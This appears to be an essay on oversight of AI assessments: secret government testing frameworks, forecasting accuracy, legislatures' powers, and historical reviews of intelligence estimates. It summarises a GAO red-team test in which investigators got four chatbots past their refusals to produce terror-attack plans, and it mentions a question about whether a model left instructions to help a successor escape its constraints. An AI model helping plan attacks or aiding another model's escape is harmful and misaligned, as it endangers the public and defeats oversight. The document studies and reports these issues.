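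The government's letter lists 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld on grounds including national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of internal deliberation. Another 28 records, mostly emails, notified AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The government said the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

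The government identified only one record on the framework's legal basis, a May draft of the executive order, and withheld that too. The emails about trusted partners start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials seem to have been approving partners before they finished the rules. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons are valid.

Secrecy about the partners is easier to defend than secrecy about the whole framework. A list of customers could reveal business secrets or give attackers a list of targets. But a framework probably contains ordinary procedures, such as how a developer submits an application or challenges a decision, and it is hard to see how all of these could endanger national security. The government still said it could not release any part of it separately.

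The Pentagon made a similar change that summer. Its office for operational testing, which checks whether new weapons work, removed public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. Army Times reported that people now need a Defense Department access card to read them, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

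This argument is serious, since facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. But two senior Democrats on the armed services committees objected that public reports help get dangerous faults fixed. The Pentagon had also cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80% the year before, so it is reasonable to suspect that officials wanted less scrutiny. Congress has a legal right to the office's annual reports, but the June order gives it no such right to the AI assessments.

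### Are secret forecasts more accurate?

Nobody outside the government can score its classified AI assessments. The best evidence about secret forecasts in general comes from Canada. David Mandel, a government psychologist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence manager, studied 1,514 forecasts from classified reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Barnes had directed the unit that produced the forecasts, which covered the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts used numerical probabilities, so Mandel and Barnes could compare these with what later happened.

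The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that did not. They accounted for about 76% of the variation in outcomes. On this measure, an analyst who gave every event the same probability would score 0%, and one who gave 100% to every event that happened and 0% to the rest would score 100%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

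The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the error by making the probabilities more extreme.

These are good results, but they do not show that secret information helped, because the study had no comparison group that answered the same questions from public sources. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts may have been easy. Few intelligence units used numbers as this one did, and doing so may have made its analysts more careful, so the findings are better evidence for numerical forecasting than for the value of secret information.

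An American forecasting tournament allowed a more direct comparison. The intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market where staff with access to classified information bet on future events. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by academics, asked volunteers to forecast the same events. Goldstein and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*, found that the project's best method was about 35% more accurate than the agencies' market.

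*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) disputes the common claim that this result proves talented amateurs forecast better than intelligence analysts. The agencies used a fairly ordinary market, whereas the project's best method combined individual forecasts with a carefully designed formula, so much of the difference may have come from the formula. Even if it did, the result suggests that access to secrets gave the agencies no large advantage on these questions.

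Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared two products that both drew on classified information: the agencies' prediction market and their written reports. The reports seldom gave numbers, so other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate. Mandel (2019) replied that it was too soon to draw this conclusion, because the analysts' interpretations might have differed from what the writers meant. His objection is an argument for stating probabilities in reports, since without them even a colleague with full access may be unable to score a report.

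So how people make and combine forecasts appears to matter at least as much as whether they have secret information. This evidence comes from political and military questions, and AI might be different. The most useful private information about a new American model is usually access to the model itself, which a developer can give to a civilian tester as easily as to the NSA. Spies probably add more for judging what an unreleased Chinese model can do, or whether a hostile government is already using AI in its attacks.

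### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The strongest reason for secrecy is that a full account of a test for dangerous capabilities can help someone cause harm. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, a public report should not explain how to exploit it before the hospital has fixed it.

Secret test questions can also make measurements more accurate, because they are less likely to end up in models' training data. A developer that does not know the exact threshold cannot tune a model to score just below it. But testers can hide the questions and still publish the score, the number of attempts and the testing conditions. METR keeps some of its tasks private and publishes its results.

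Secrecy may make assessments more candid, because authors can describe a company's or an ally's failings without embarrassing anyone, and developers may reveal weaknesses they would hide from competitors. But secrecy also makes it easier for a superior to soften a finding without anyone noticing. An intelligence analyst who faces such pressure can complain to an independent ombuds at ODNI, but a tester at CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency, does not have that protection.

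The most important drawback of classifying an assessment is that fewer people look for mistakes in it. A classified benchmark could have as many faults as FrontierMath or SWE-bench Pro, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

The few people who see a classified result may also have one-sided reasons to challenge it. A developer has strong reason to protest if the NSA wrongly calls its model dangerous, but little reason to if the NSA wrongly calls it safe. Over time, corrections would remove false alarms but leave missed dangers in place. Independent critics would be more likely to challenge a result that was too reassuring, but the order gives them no right to see the classified results.

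Secrecy also makes selective release easier. A company can announce that its review went well, or an official can quote one alarming finding to justify a decision, and outsiders cannot compare the claim with the full text. Before the Iraq war, American officials released a public version of an intelligence estimate that sounded more certain than the classified one.

Finally, there is no public record of classified AI assessments to score for accuracy. People with access could partly solve this problem by scoring a secret record. The Canadian study was possible because the analysts had stated probabilities and people with access were willing to check them against what happened. The NSA could do the same by recording a probability with each AI assessment, having cleared researchers compare it with later events, and publishing only the totals.

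### Public summaries with classified annexes

A government can publish part of a document and classify the rest. The Senate committee does this in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which explains each section of the bill in public and puts the secret budget figures in a classified annex. Two other committees and the president receive the annex, and any senator can read it under the committee's rules. The agencies have also published the main judgements of some NIEs, including the one on Iran, while keeping the evidence secret.

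The public part of an AI model's assessment could include the verdict with a numerical probability, a general description of the testing conditions and a note of whether any agency dissented. The classified annex could contain the tasks, the software flaws and any intelligence about attackers. Readers would still have to trust the testers on the details, but they could see whether the government changed its verdict and later check whether it was right.

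The main danger is that the summary will sound more certain than the annex. The people who approved the full text should also approve the summary, and someone independent should compare the two, as METR did when it judged Anthropic's redactions. A reviewer with a security clearance could do the same for the NSA, as long as the government could not stop her from saying publicly that the summary was misleading.

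A split format would work less well when the verdict itself is sensitive. If the government announces that a model can break into power stations, the announcement may attract attackers even if it doesn't explain how. Officials could delay the summary until the developer had restricted the model or the operators had repaired their systems. Temporary delays to CAISI's reports may have become permanent, and a fixed deadline would make that harder.

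## What can legislators do with an AI assessment today?

Legislators can order their own AI assessments, and in 2026 an American senator used this power to have government investigators secretly test four popular chatbots. Legislators have less power over assessments that other people write. Developers and governments send them very little, the people they question often don't have to answer, and no American, British or EU law appears to give a legislature a vote on the contents of an AI assessment.

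### Commissioning an assessment

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates for the US Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, asked it to find out how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. Her party controlled neither chamber at the time, so a member can commission work from GAO without being in the majority.

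GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk (2026). It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. In spring 2026, investigators tested each chatbot once, without telling the developers, to see whether it would help them plan the attack.

All four chatbots resisted at first, but each gave the investigators usable information in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the results by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable, though some contained mistakes such as misplaced roads. GAO did not publish its prompts or methods, or which chatbot produced which result.

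Unlike METR and AISI, GAO did not need a developer's permission. The companies could comment on its report but not rewrite it. This independence is an advantage of commissioning an assessment, although it meant that GAO could test only products already on sale.

Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and could not compare chatbots tested on different scenarios. GAO agreed on both points. One success shows that someone can defeat a chatbot's safeguards, but after a single successful test, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of such attempts runs from about 2.5% to 100%.

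Anthropic also raised a more serious objection, that GAO had not checked what the investigators could have achieved without AI. GAO itself wrote that the details were not novel and that many were available online, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Its main concern was speed, because plans that could have taken weeks or months had taken hours. This claim matters most for policy, but GAO did not test it by timing anyone planning an attack with only a search engine. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Hong and colleagues included an internet-only group in their biology trial to make this kind of comparison.

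OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of other sources. The complaint seems fair, because the investigators had assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

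The report was also somewhat out of date when it appeared. GAO dated it 16 October and released it on 18 November, more than five months after the tests, and all four companies said their products had improved in the meantime. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody independent checked this. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Hassan responded that the older models are still available.

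GAO made no recommendations because it usually directs them to federal agencies, and these products belong to private companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Hassan concluded that companies should not be able to release a model until it is clear that they have safeguards against this kind of misuse. The tests support her view that existing safeguards can fail. But she told NHPR that investigators had exploited all four platforms to get instructions that included how to build a bomb, when GAO had tried that scenario on only two. Legislators who commission an assessment often hope to use it to support a bill, so their descriptions of it are worth checking against the text.

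Congress can also pass laws that require the executive branch to produce assessments. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several such requirements in the most recent annual defence act. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to form a team on AI model assessment, which must write a department-wide framework covering testing procedures, performance and security. Section 6603 calls for policies on testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies. In these provisions, Congress mostly ordered the development of assessment methods and left officials to judge particular models.

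According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, section 709 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the director of national intelligence to analyse the risks of granting a licence to export AI technology. The president and the congressional intelligence committees would have to receive the analysis at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted the licence.

This deadline is the most useful part of the section because it would give legislators an assessment while the decision was still open. The committees could not veto a licence, but they would have three months to object in public or try to change the law. However, making every licence wait 90 days could weaken the section, because officials would have a strong reason to argue that particular exports fell outside it, or to write short, standard analyses with little useful information.

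Other sections of the bill call for a review of how the agencies use AI in lethal targeting, and for regular reports on novel uses of AI before the agencies deploy them. The bill would also repeal older reporting duties that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

### Receiving assessments

California and New York have the most important American laws on what AI developers must report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

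The summaries about internal use are potentially the most valuable of these documents, since the public may not know that an internal model exists. But they go to emergency officials, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the Legislature is due to get an annual report with anonymised and combined information about incidents. A legislator could learn from it how many incidents developers had reported, but not which companies had reported them.

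The emergency office and the attorney general may also forward individual incident reports to the Legislature, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk, so legislators who want those would probably have to ask the developers or change the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the two closer together. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and issue annual reports. As in California, the legislature will mostly depend on what another part of the state government decides to pass on.

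No federal law requires developers to file such reports. Some leading proposals in Congress would require incident reporting but may not change who reads the reports first. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would have companies notify the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Sending reports to an agency makes sense because it can act within hours, keep technical staff and protect a company's secrets more easily than a legislature with dozens or hundreds of members. But an agency that misreads a report, or would rather not act on it, is unlikely to tell legislators. A legislature could keep most of the advantages of using an agency by also giving one committee and its staff the right to read the original reports.

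### Examining assessments

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their new models and the implications for cybersecurity. Anews, citing Axios, describes the briefings as among the first that lawmakers had received from the companies on the subject. A committee aide called them "proactive engagement".

The committee got these briefings without using any formal power, while Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview from the general public. But the companies could choose what to present, and because the sessions were classified, the staff could not freely ask outside experts whether the companies' accounts were complete. The public has no record of what the staff asked or whether their questions affected either company's assessment.

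Members also saw a demonstration of AI models with their safeguards disabled. One member, the Republican August Pfluger, called it "very scary". Demonstrations like this can persuade busy people that a danger exists, but the audience seldom learns how many failed attempts preceded the one it saw.

Members also write letters, usually with less success. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (3 August 2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked six senior officials nine questions. They wrote after the Commerce Department used export controls in June to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, which led the company to disable both for everyone. The department had cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as only a narrow finding about a way around the models' safeguards.

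Several of the questions were about how the government assesses models. The senators asked which agencies judge the risk, whether independent experts can take part in benchmarking, and how a company can challenge a finding with technical evidence. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated failure of safeguards from a fixable vulnerability or a capability too dangerous to release. These are sensible questions about method, and the senators could ask them without running a test.

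They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. If the administration did reply, it did not satisfy its critics. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described a continuing push for answers in October. Companies whose models the government might test had more access to the framework than the senators did. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits.

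The senators' problem was that they were in the minority and a letter does not compel anyone to answer. Security clearances were not the obstacle, since members of Congress can receive classified information without the vetting their staff need, and Gillibrand sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

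In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that.

Members of the majority could make stronger threats, but a company could still respond at first by pointing to what it had already published. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee, opened an investigation into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. On the same day the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. An OpenAI spokesperson answered both senators by pointing to the company's own detailed report, according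 to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

The best example of Congress's own auditors examining AI assessments is GAO's December 2024 review of 17 risk assessments by the federal agencies that protect critical infrastructure, such as dams and emergency services. FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says* reports that 16 of them considered potential risks from AI, but none measured both how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. Ten did not connect their plans for reducing risk to particular risks.

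GAO found these faults by comparing each document with a list of things that a risk assessment should contain, so it did not have to decide how dangerous AI is. It traced the gaps partly to the guidance that the agencies had received, and the Department of Homeland Security accepted the recommendation to improve that guidance. This is decent evidence that legislative staff can find weaknesses in a method. It does not show that later assessments became more accurate, because an agency can add a probability to a template without a good way to estimate it.

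In Britain, select committees of the House of Commons can call for witnesses and documents, and the government normally replies to their reports. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used these powers to examine AI governance. In a May 2024 report, it was concerned that the institute now known as AISI had reportedly been unable to test some developers' models before release. It asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access and give their reasons. This scrutiny was useful because AISI's assessments of the models it did test would not show which tests were missing. But the committee could only press ministers, and neither had the legal power to make developers provide access.

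Members of the European Parliament can question the European Commission about its AI Office, in writing or at hearings. Two of the Parliament's committees also set up a joint working group to follow how the Commission implements the AI Act. In March 2025, several members who had helped negotiate the Act objected that a draft of the Code of Practice let developers treat some risks, including those to fundamental rights, as optional. The final code lists only four risks that signatories must always assess, though they must also look for others, so the members got at most part of what they wanted.

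Members of the European Parliament have less influence over individual assessments. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets that developers disclose, and gives the Parliament no general right to read what developers submit. A member can ask whether the AI Office is checking a model's safety report, but will usually have to rely on the Commission's description of the result.

### Approving assessments

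None of these legislatures votes on the text of an AI assessment. Even when a member of Congress requests one from GAO, the auditors decide what goes in it. GAO's rules do let that member delay publication for up to 30 days, which may explain most of the gap between the date on the chatbot report and its release.

Developers often have more say over assessments than legislators do, as OpenAI did over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A legislature that wanted to approve assessments would be seeking a kind of influence companies already have, though for different reasons and with less knowledge of the models.

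The closest thing to legislative approval of an AI assessment is the EU's procedure for changing a risk threshold. The European Commission can change the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Parliament or the governments of the member states can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if they ask for more time, but neither can edit the proposal. Voting on a threshold seems a better use of legislators' power than voting on a model's test results, because a threshold is partly a value judgement.

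### What the November elections change

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From 3 January 2027 they will control the committees and their subpoena power. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, expect them to use that power widely. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee and plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks.

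The committees could subpoena documents that developers leave out of system cards, such as early drafts of a risk report or the internal objections to it. Companies can ask for confidential treatment, but trade secrecy is not usually a legal ground for refusing to hand documents over to Congress. The committees may not understand what they receive, since few congressional staff have tested an advanced model.

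The new chairs will also be in a better position to request the secret testing framework. The government refused to give it to Protect Democracy under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act does not authorise withholding information from Congress. The Justice Department has long read this provision as covering committees and their chairs, while treating individual members much like the general public. The executive branch could still claim a constitutional privilege, and the courts can take years to settle such disputes, by which time the models would be obsolete.

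Democrats would need Republican votes to pass new reporting duties over President Trump's veto, because an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. The elections therefore add more to Democrats' power to examine assessments than to their power to require new ones.

Committee boundaries may be a harder problem to solve. An assessment of one model's cyber capabilities could concern the committees on homeland security, commerce, intelligence and the armed forces, and each might see a different part of the evidence. In late November, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chairman had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia executives about chip exports. He argued that the committee's members were especially well placed to ask the questions because they receive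 regular intelligence briefings.

A single panel on AI could bring these parts together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that a few days later members still had not agreed on a new Senate committee.

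The committee leaders have an interest in keeping their power, but their argument against a new panel is reasonable. A new panel would have to hire staff and learn the subject while models kept changing, and existing committees already control the relevant laws and budgets. Earlier congressional groups on AI were slow to produce results. A bipartisan Senate group formed by Schumer recommended at least $32 billion in spending in 2024, and Congress has done little to follow up. The two leaders of a 24-member House task force from the last Congress did not introduce a bill packaging more than 20 earlier proposals until April 2026.

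But those groups were set up to recommend policy, so they are weak evidence of how a panel with subpoena power and a permanent staff would perform. Such a panel could question the same developer after each release and compare its answers. It would be worth having mainly if it hired people who had run evaluations and if the intelligence committees agreed to share what they knew.

House members from both parties have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. They want it to quickly identify the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so they will have to rely on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to learn what happened.

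## What happened when legislatures reviewed intelligence estimates?

Congress began reviewing AI assessments so recently that nobody can yet tell whether its reviews have made them more accurate. It has reviewed intelligence estimates for much longer, and later events have shown whether some of those estimates were right. The best-known reviews concern foreign missiles, Iraq's weapons and Russian interference in the 2016 election. The reviewers found serious faults in how analysts had reasoned and written. But correcting these faults did not reliably improve the conclusions, and the missile estimate that many in Congress attacked proved more accurate than its replacement.

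### Foreign missiles

In the mid-1990s many Republicans in Congress wanted a national defence against ballistic missiles, while the Clinton administration preferred to wait. The choice depended largely on how soon another country could build an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. In *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), known as NIE 95-19, the National Intelligence Council concluded that no country other than the declared nuclear powers would develop or acquire a ballistic missile in the next 15 years that could threaten Canada or the contiguous 48 states.

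The rest of the text was less certain than this headline. North Korea was developing the Taepo Dong 2, which might reach parts of Alaska and the westernmost Hawaiian islands. If its programme was more aggressive than analysts thought likely, and progressed faster than they thought possible, North Korea might have a true ICBM "as early as 2010", the last year the forecast covered. In the closing section, analysts called the likelihood of any such missile by 2010 "low", which is weaker than saying that no country would have one.

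At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in December 1996, Senator Arlen Specter recalled that some officials had used the estimate to justify deferring a missile defence, and that some critics had said politics shaped it. By then, two sets of reviewers had examined the estimate.

The first review came from GAO, at the request of Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) checked the estimate against five standards, taken from the published views of senior intelligence officials and others, rather than judging the missile threat itself. It concluded that the estimate's main judgement implied 100% certainty, which the estimate's own caveats did not support. The estimate had presented assumptions as findings, including the assumption that no country with ICBMs would sell one, and had not explored less likely futures. It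 had recorded 12 dissents, but none in the key judgements at the front.

GAO also found much less evidence in this estimate than in two from 1993. It could not find out why, because the head of the CIA had refused to let the auditors see officials or files, saying that such reviews were the intelligence committees' job.

Congress then required a review by a panel of outside experts, chaired by Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA. The CIA's *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"* (1996) found no evidence of political influence but called the estimate "politically naive". The panel said that managers had let the work drift for months and then rushed it, and that successive changes of title had narrowed the question. It thought it foolish not to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully. It also criticised the estimate for neglecting cruise missiles and the motives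 of the countries concerned, and wanted a standing team to look for threats the agencies hadn't expected.

Yet the panel agreed with the main conclusion. It thought the estimate's worst fault was perhaps that it left out much of the best evidence for that conclusion. The estimate did not mention, for example, that China, with far greater resources than North Korea, had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs.

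GAO thought the estimate was too certain, while the panel thought the case for it was stronger than it looked. Both could be right, because an author can overstate a conclusion and also fail to present the best case for it. The difference shows why access matters, since GAO could see that the estimate presented little evidence, but only someone who had read the supporting files could tell that there was more.

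### The Rumsfeld Commission and the 1999 estimate

The same defence act set up a third review, under the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Congressional leaders nominated its nine members, and the head of the CIA appointed them. Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, writes in the critical account *Rumsfeld Reprise* that Republicans chose six of the nine, which broke with the custom of proportionate appointments.

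The Rumsfeld Commission had six months and wide access to secret data and experts. Its members disagreed about how to respond to missile threats but agreed unanimously about the threat itself. The commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998) warned that a country with a well-developed missile industry based on the Soviet Scud could, with the foreign help then available, first fly a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one. It added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

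Less than seven weeks later, North Korea tried to launch a satellite on a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong 1. The launch failed, but American intelligence had not known about the third stage. Many people took this as proof that the commission was right. The CIA did not immediately agree. *Missile Controversies*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported in January 1999 that the agency still expected the threat to be about a decade away.

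The agencies changed their approach in their next full estimate. Its public summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), projected that by 2015 the United States would "most likely" face an ICBM threat from North Korea, "probably" one from Iran and "possibly" one from Iraq.

Robert Walpole, who oversaw the estimate, explained the changes to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). The agencies now considered what a country could do as well as what it was likely to do. They dated a threat from the first successful flight test, not from deployment, and considered threats to all 50 states. They had asked former members of the Rumsfeld Commission to comment on drafts, though they did not always take the advice.

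These changes made the threat look closer even if foreign engineers had made no progress. *Assessing the Assessment* (Cirincione 2000) argued that they explained almost all of the difference from earlier estimates. Using the date a missile could be tested, instead of the date it could be deployed, brought the threat forward by about five years. Treating the tip of Alaska's Aleutian Islands as the nearest target, instead of Seattle, reduced the range a missile needed by about 5,000 kilometres.

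Thielmann thinks the agencies made this change to appease Republican critics. But it may have been an improvement, since GAO and the Gates panel had both asked for more attention to unlikely outcomes, and a country can threaten a city with a single working missile. According to the summary, some analysts thought the word "could" gave too much credence to implausible developments. The agencies could have avoided much of the confusion by giving dates under both the old and new standards.

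The North Korean launch also makes it hard to say how much the commission influenced the estimate. Analysts might have changed their approach after that surprise even if nobody in Congress had complained.

### What North Korea and Iran did

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995: no new missile threat to the contiguous states by 2010 | Correct |
| 1998: a country like North Korea or Iran could fly a long-range missile about five years after deciding to | Neither tested an ICBM by 2003 |
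| 1999: North Korea "most likely" an ICBM threat by 2015 | First ICBM test in 2017, after a satellite launch in 2012 |
| 1999: Iran "probably" an ICBM threat by 2015 | No ICBM by 2015 or since |
| 1999: Iraq "possibly" an ICBM threat by 2015 | No ICBM |

North Korea did not test the Taepo Dong 2 until 2006, when the missile failed soon after launch. North Korea later used a version of that rocket to put satellites into orbit, and first tested an ICBM, the Hwasong-14, in July 2017, according to CSIS, a Washington research centre. The Congressional Research Service records further ICBM tests from 2022 to October 2024. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency believed North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and Iran had none.

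The 1995 estimate was therefore right about its main question. This doesn't refute GAO's criticism, because a more cautious analyst who saw a 10% chance of a new ICBM by 2010 would also have expected none.

The 1999 estimate is harder to judge. If only a missile test counts, North Korea missed the 2015 date by two years. But Walpole's agencies treated a space launcher as a potential ICBM, and by that standard North Korea's 2012 satellite launch arguably made them right. They were wrong about Iran, unless the small rocket that put an Iranian satellite into orbit in 2009 counts as such a launcher.

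The commission's forecast is even harder to judge, because nobody outside the two governments knows when, or whether, either decided to build an ICBM, and the five years began only with that decision. But the commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were already pursuing missiles to do it, so most readers would have assumed that the five years had begun. Thielmann concluded in 2003 that the commission had been wrong about either the two countries' intentions or their speed. The evidence better supports what the commission said about short warning. The third stage of North Korea's rocket surprised the agencies in 1998, and in 2017 the Defense Intelligence Agency had to move up its date for a reliable North Korean ICBM by two years, according to the Washington Post.

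Intelligence agencies still use the commission's wording. In March 2026 they wrote that Iran had space launchers it "could use" to develop an ICBM by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so", according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*. Like "cannot rule out" in a developer's assessment, this wording is nearly impossible to prove wrong, and it is easy to misread. The Washington Times reported that, according to an earlier defence assessment, Iran "will field" 60 long-range missiles by 2035, but in the sentence the newspaper quoted, the agency described only what Iran could do.

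### Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, President George W. Bush was asking Congress to authorise war with Iraq, and the intelligence agencies had no current National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Democratic members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, including its chairman, Bob Graham, asked for one. The agencies wrote about 90 pages in under three weeks and delivered them on 1 October. Both chambers had voted to authorise war by the early hours of 11 October.

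The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed an active nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading experts on uranium centrifuges, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for centrifuges, and the tubes turned out to be for ordinary rockets.

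Three days later the agencies released a public paper that sounded much more certain. They had cut phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read like facts. The paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that the Energy Department was among them. It also suggested that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland, in terms that the classified text did not support.

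Members of Congress could read the full estimate in secure rooms, but few did. In 2004 the Washington Post reported, citing congressional aides who guarded the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. More senators later said they had read the full estimate. Graham read it and voted against the war. He wrote in 2005 that the difference between the secret and public versions had added to his doubts.

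The senators' request for the estimate therefore did some good, because without it the agencies might not have set out their disagreements in one document before the vote. But the agencies had little time to resolve those disagreements before the deadline, and most legislators did not use what the committee had obtained.

After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The Senate committee, now under Republican control, investigated for about a year and interviewed more than 200 people. In July 2004 it unanimously approved its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, which concluded that most of the major key judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

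The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as confirmation. It also described "layering", in which analysts built one judgement on another without accounting for the uncertainty in the first. If a conclusion requires three independent judgements to be true and each is 80% likely, the conclusion is about 51% likely. Much of the case on mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question directly. He later admitted making up his story.

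That autumn, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had essentially destroyed its chemical weapons the same year. The committee was right that the estimate was badly wrong, but its staff already knew that searchers had found no stockpiles, which made the analysts' mistakes easier to see. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that better methods would have made the analysts less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before and had obstructed inspectors, so it was reasonable to suspect him.

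The committee agreed less about political pressure. It found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts into changing their judgements. Several Democrats replied that this test was too narrow, because analysts knew what the administration wanted to hear. The committee left the question of how officials had used the intelligence in public to a second phase, which it did not finish until June 2008, when Democrats controlled the Senate. It approved the main report from that phase by 10 votes to 5.

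Congress passed a law in December 2004 that created the post of director of national intelligence and required reviews of analytic quality. The law owed more to the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 than to the Iraq report, but it led to the first version of Directive 203, whose standards directly addressed faults the committee had found, such as hidden assumptions and poorly described sources. It is hard to say whether those standards have made estimates more accurate, because too few estimates from before or after can be scored.

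### Russian interference in 2016

In December 2016 President Barack Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to complete an assessment of Russia's interference in that year's election before he left office. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA released a public version on 6 January 2017. They judged that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in the election and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he had developed a clear preference for Donald Trump.

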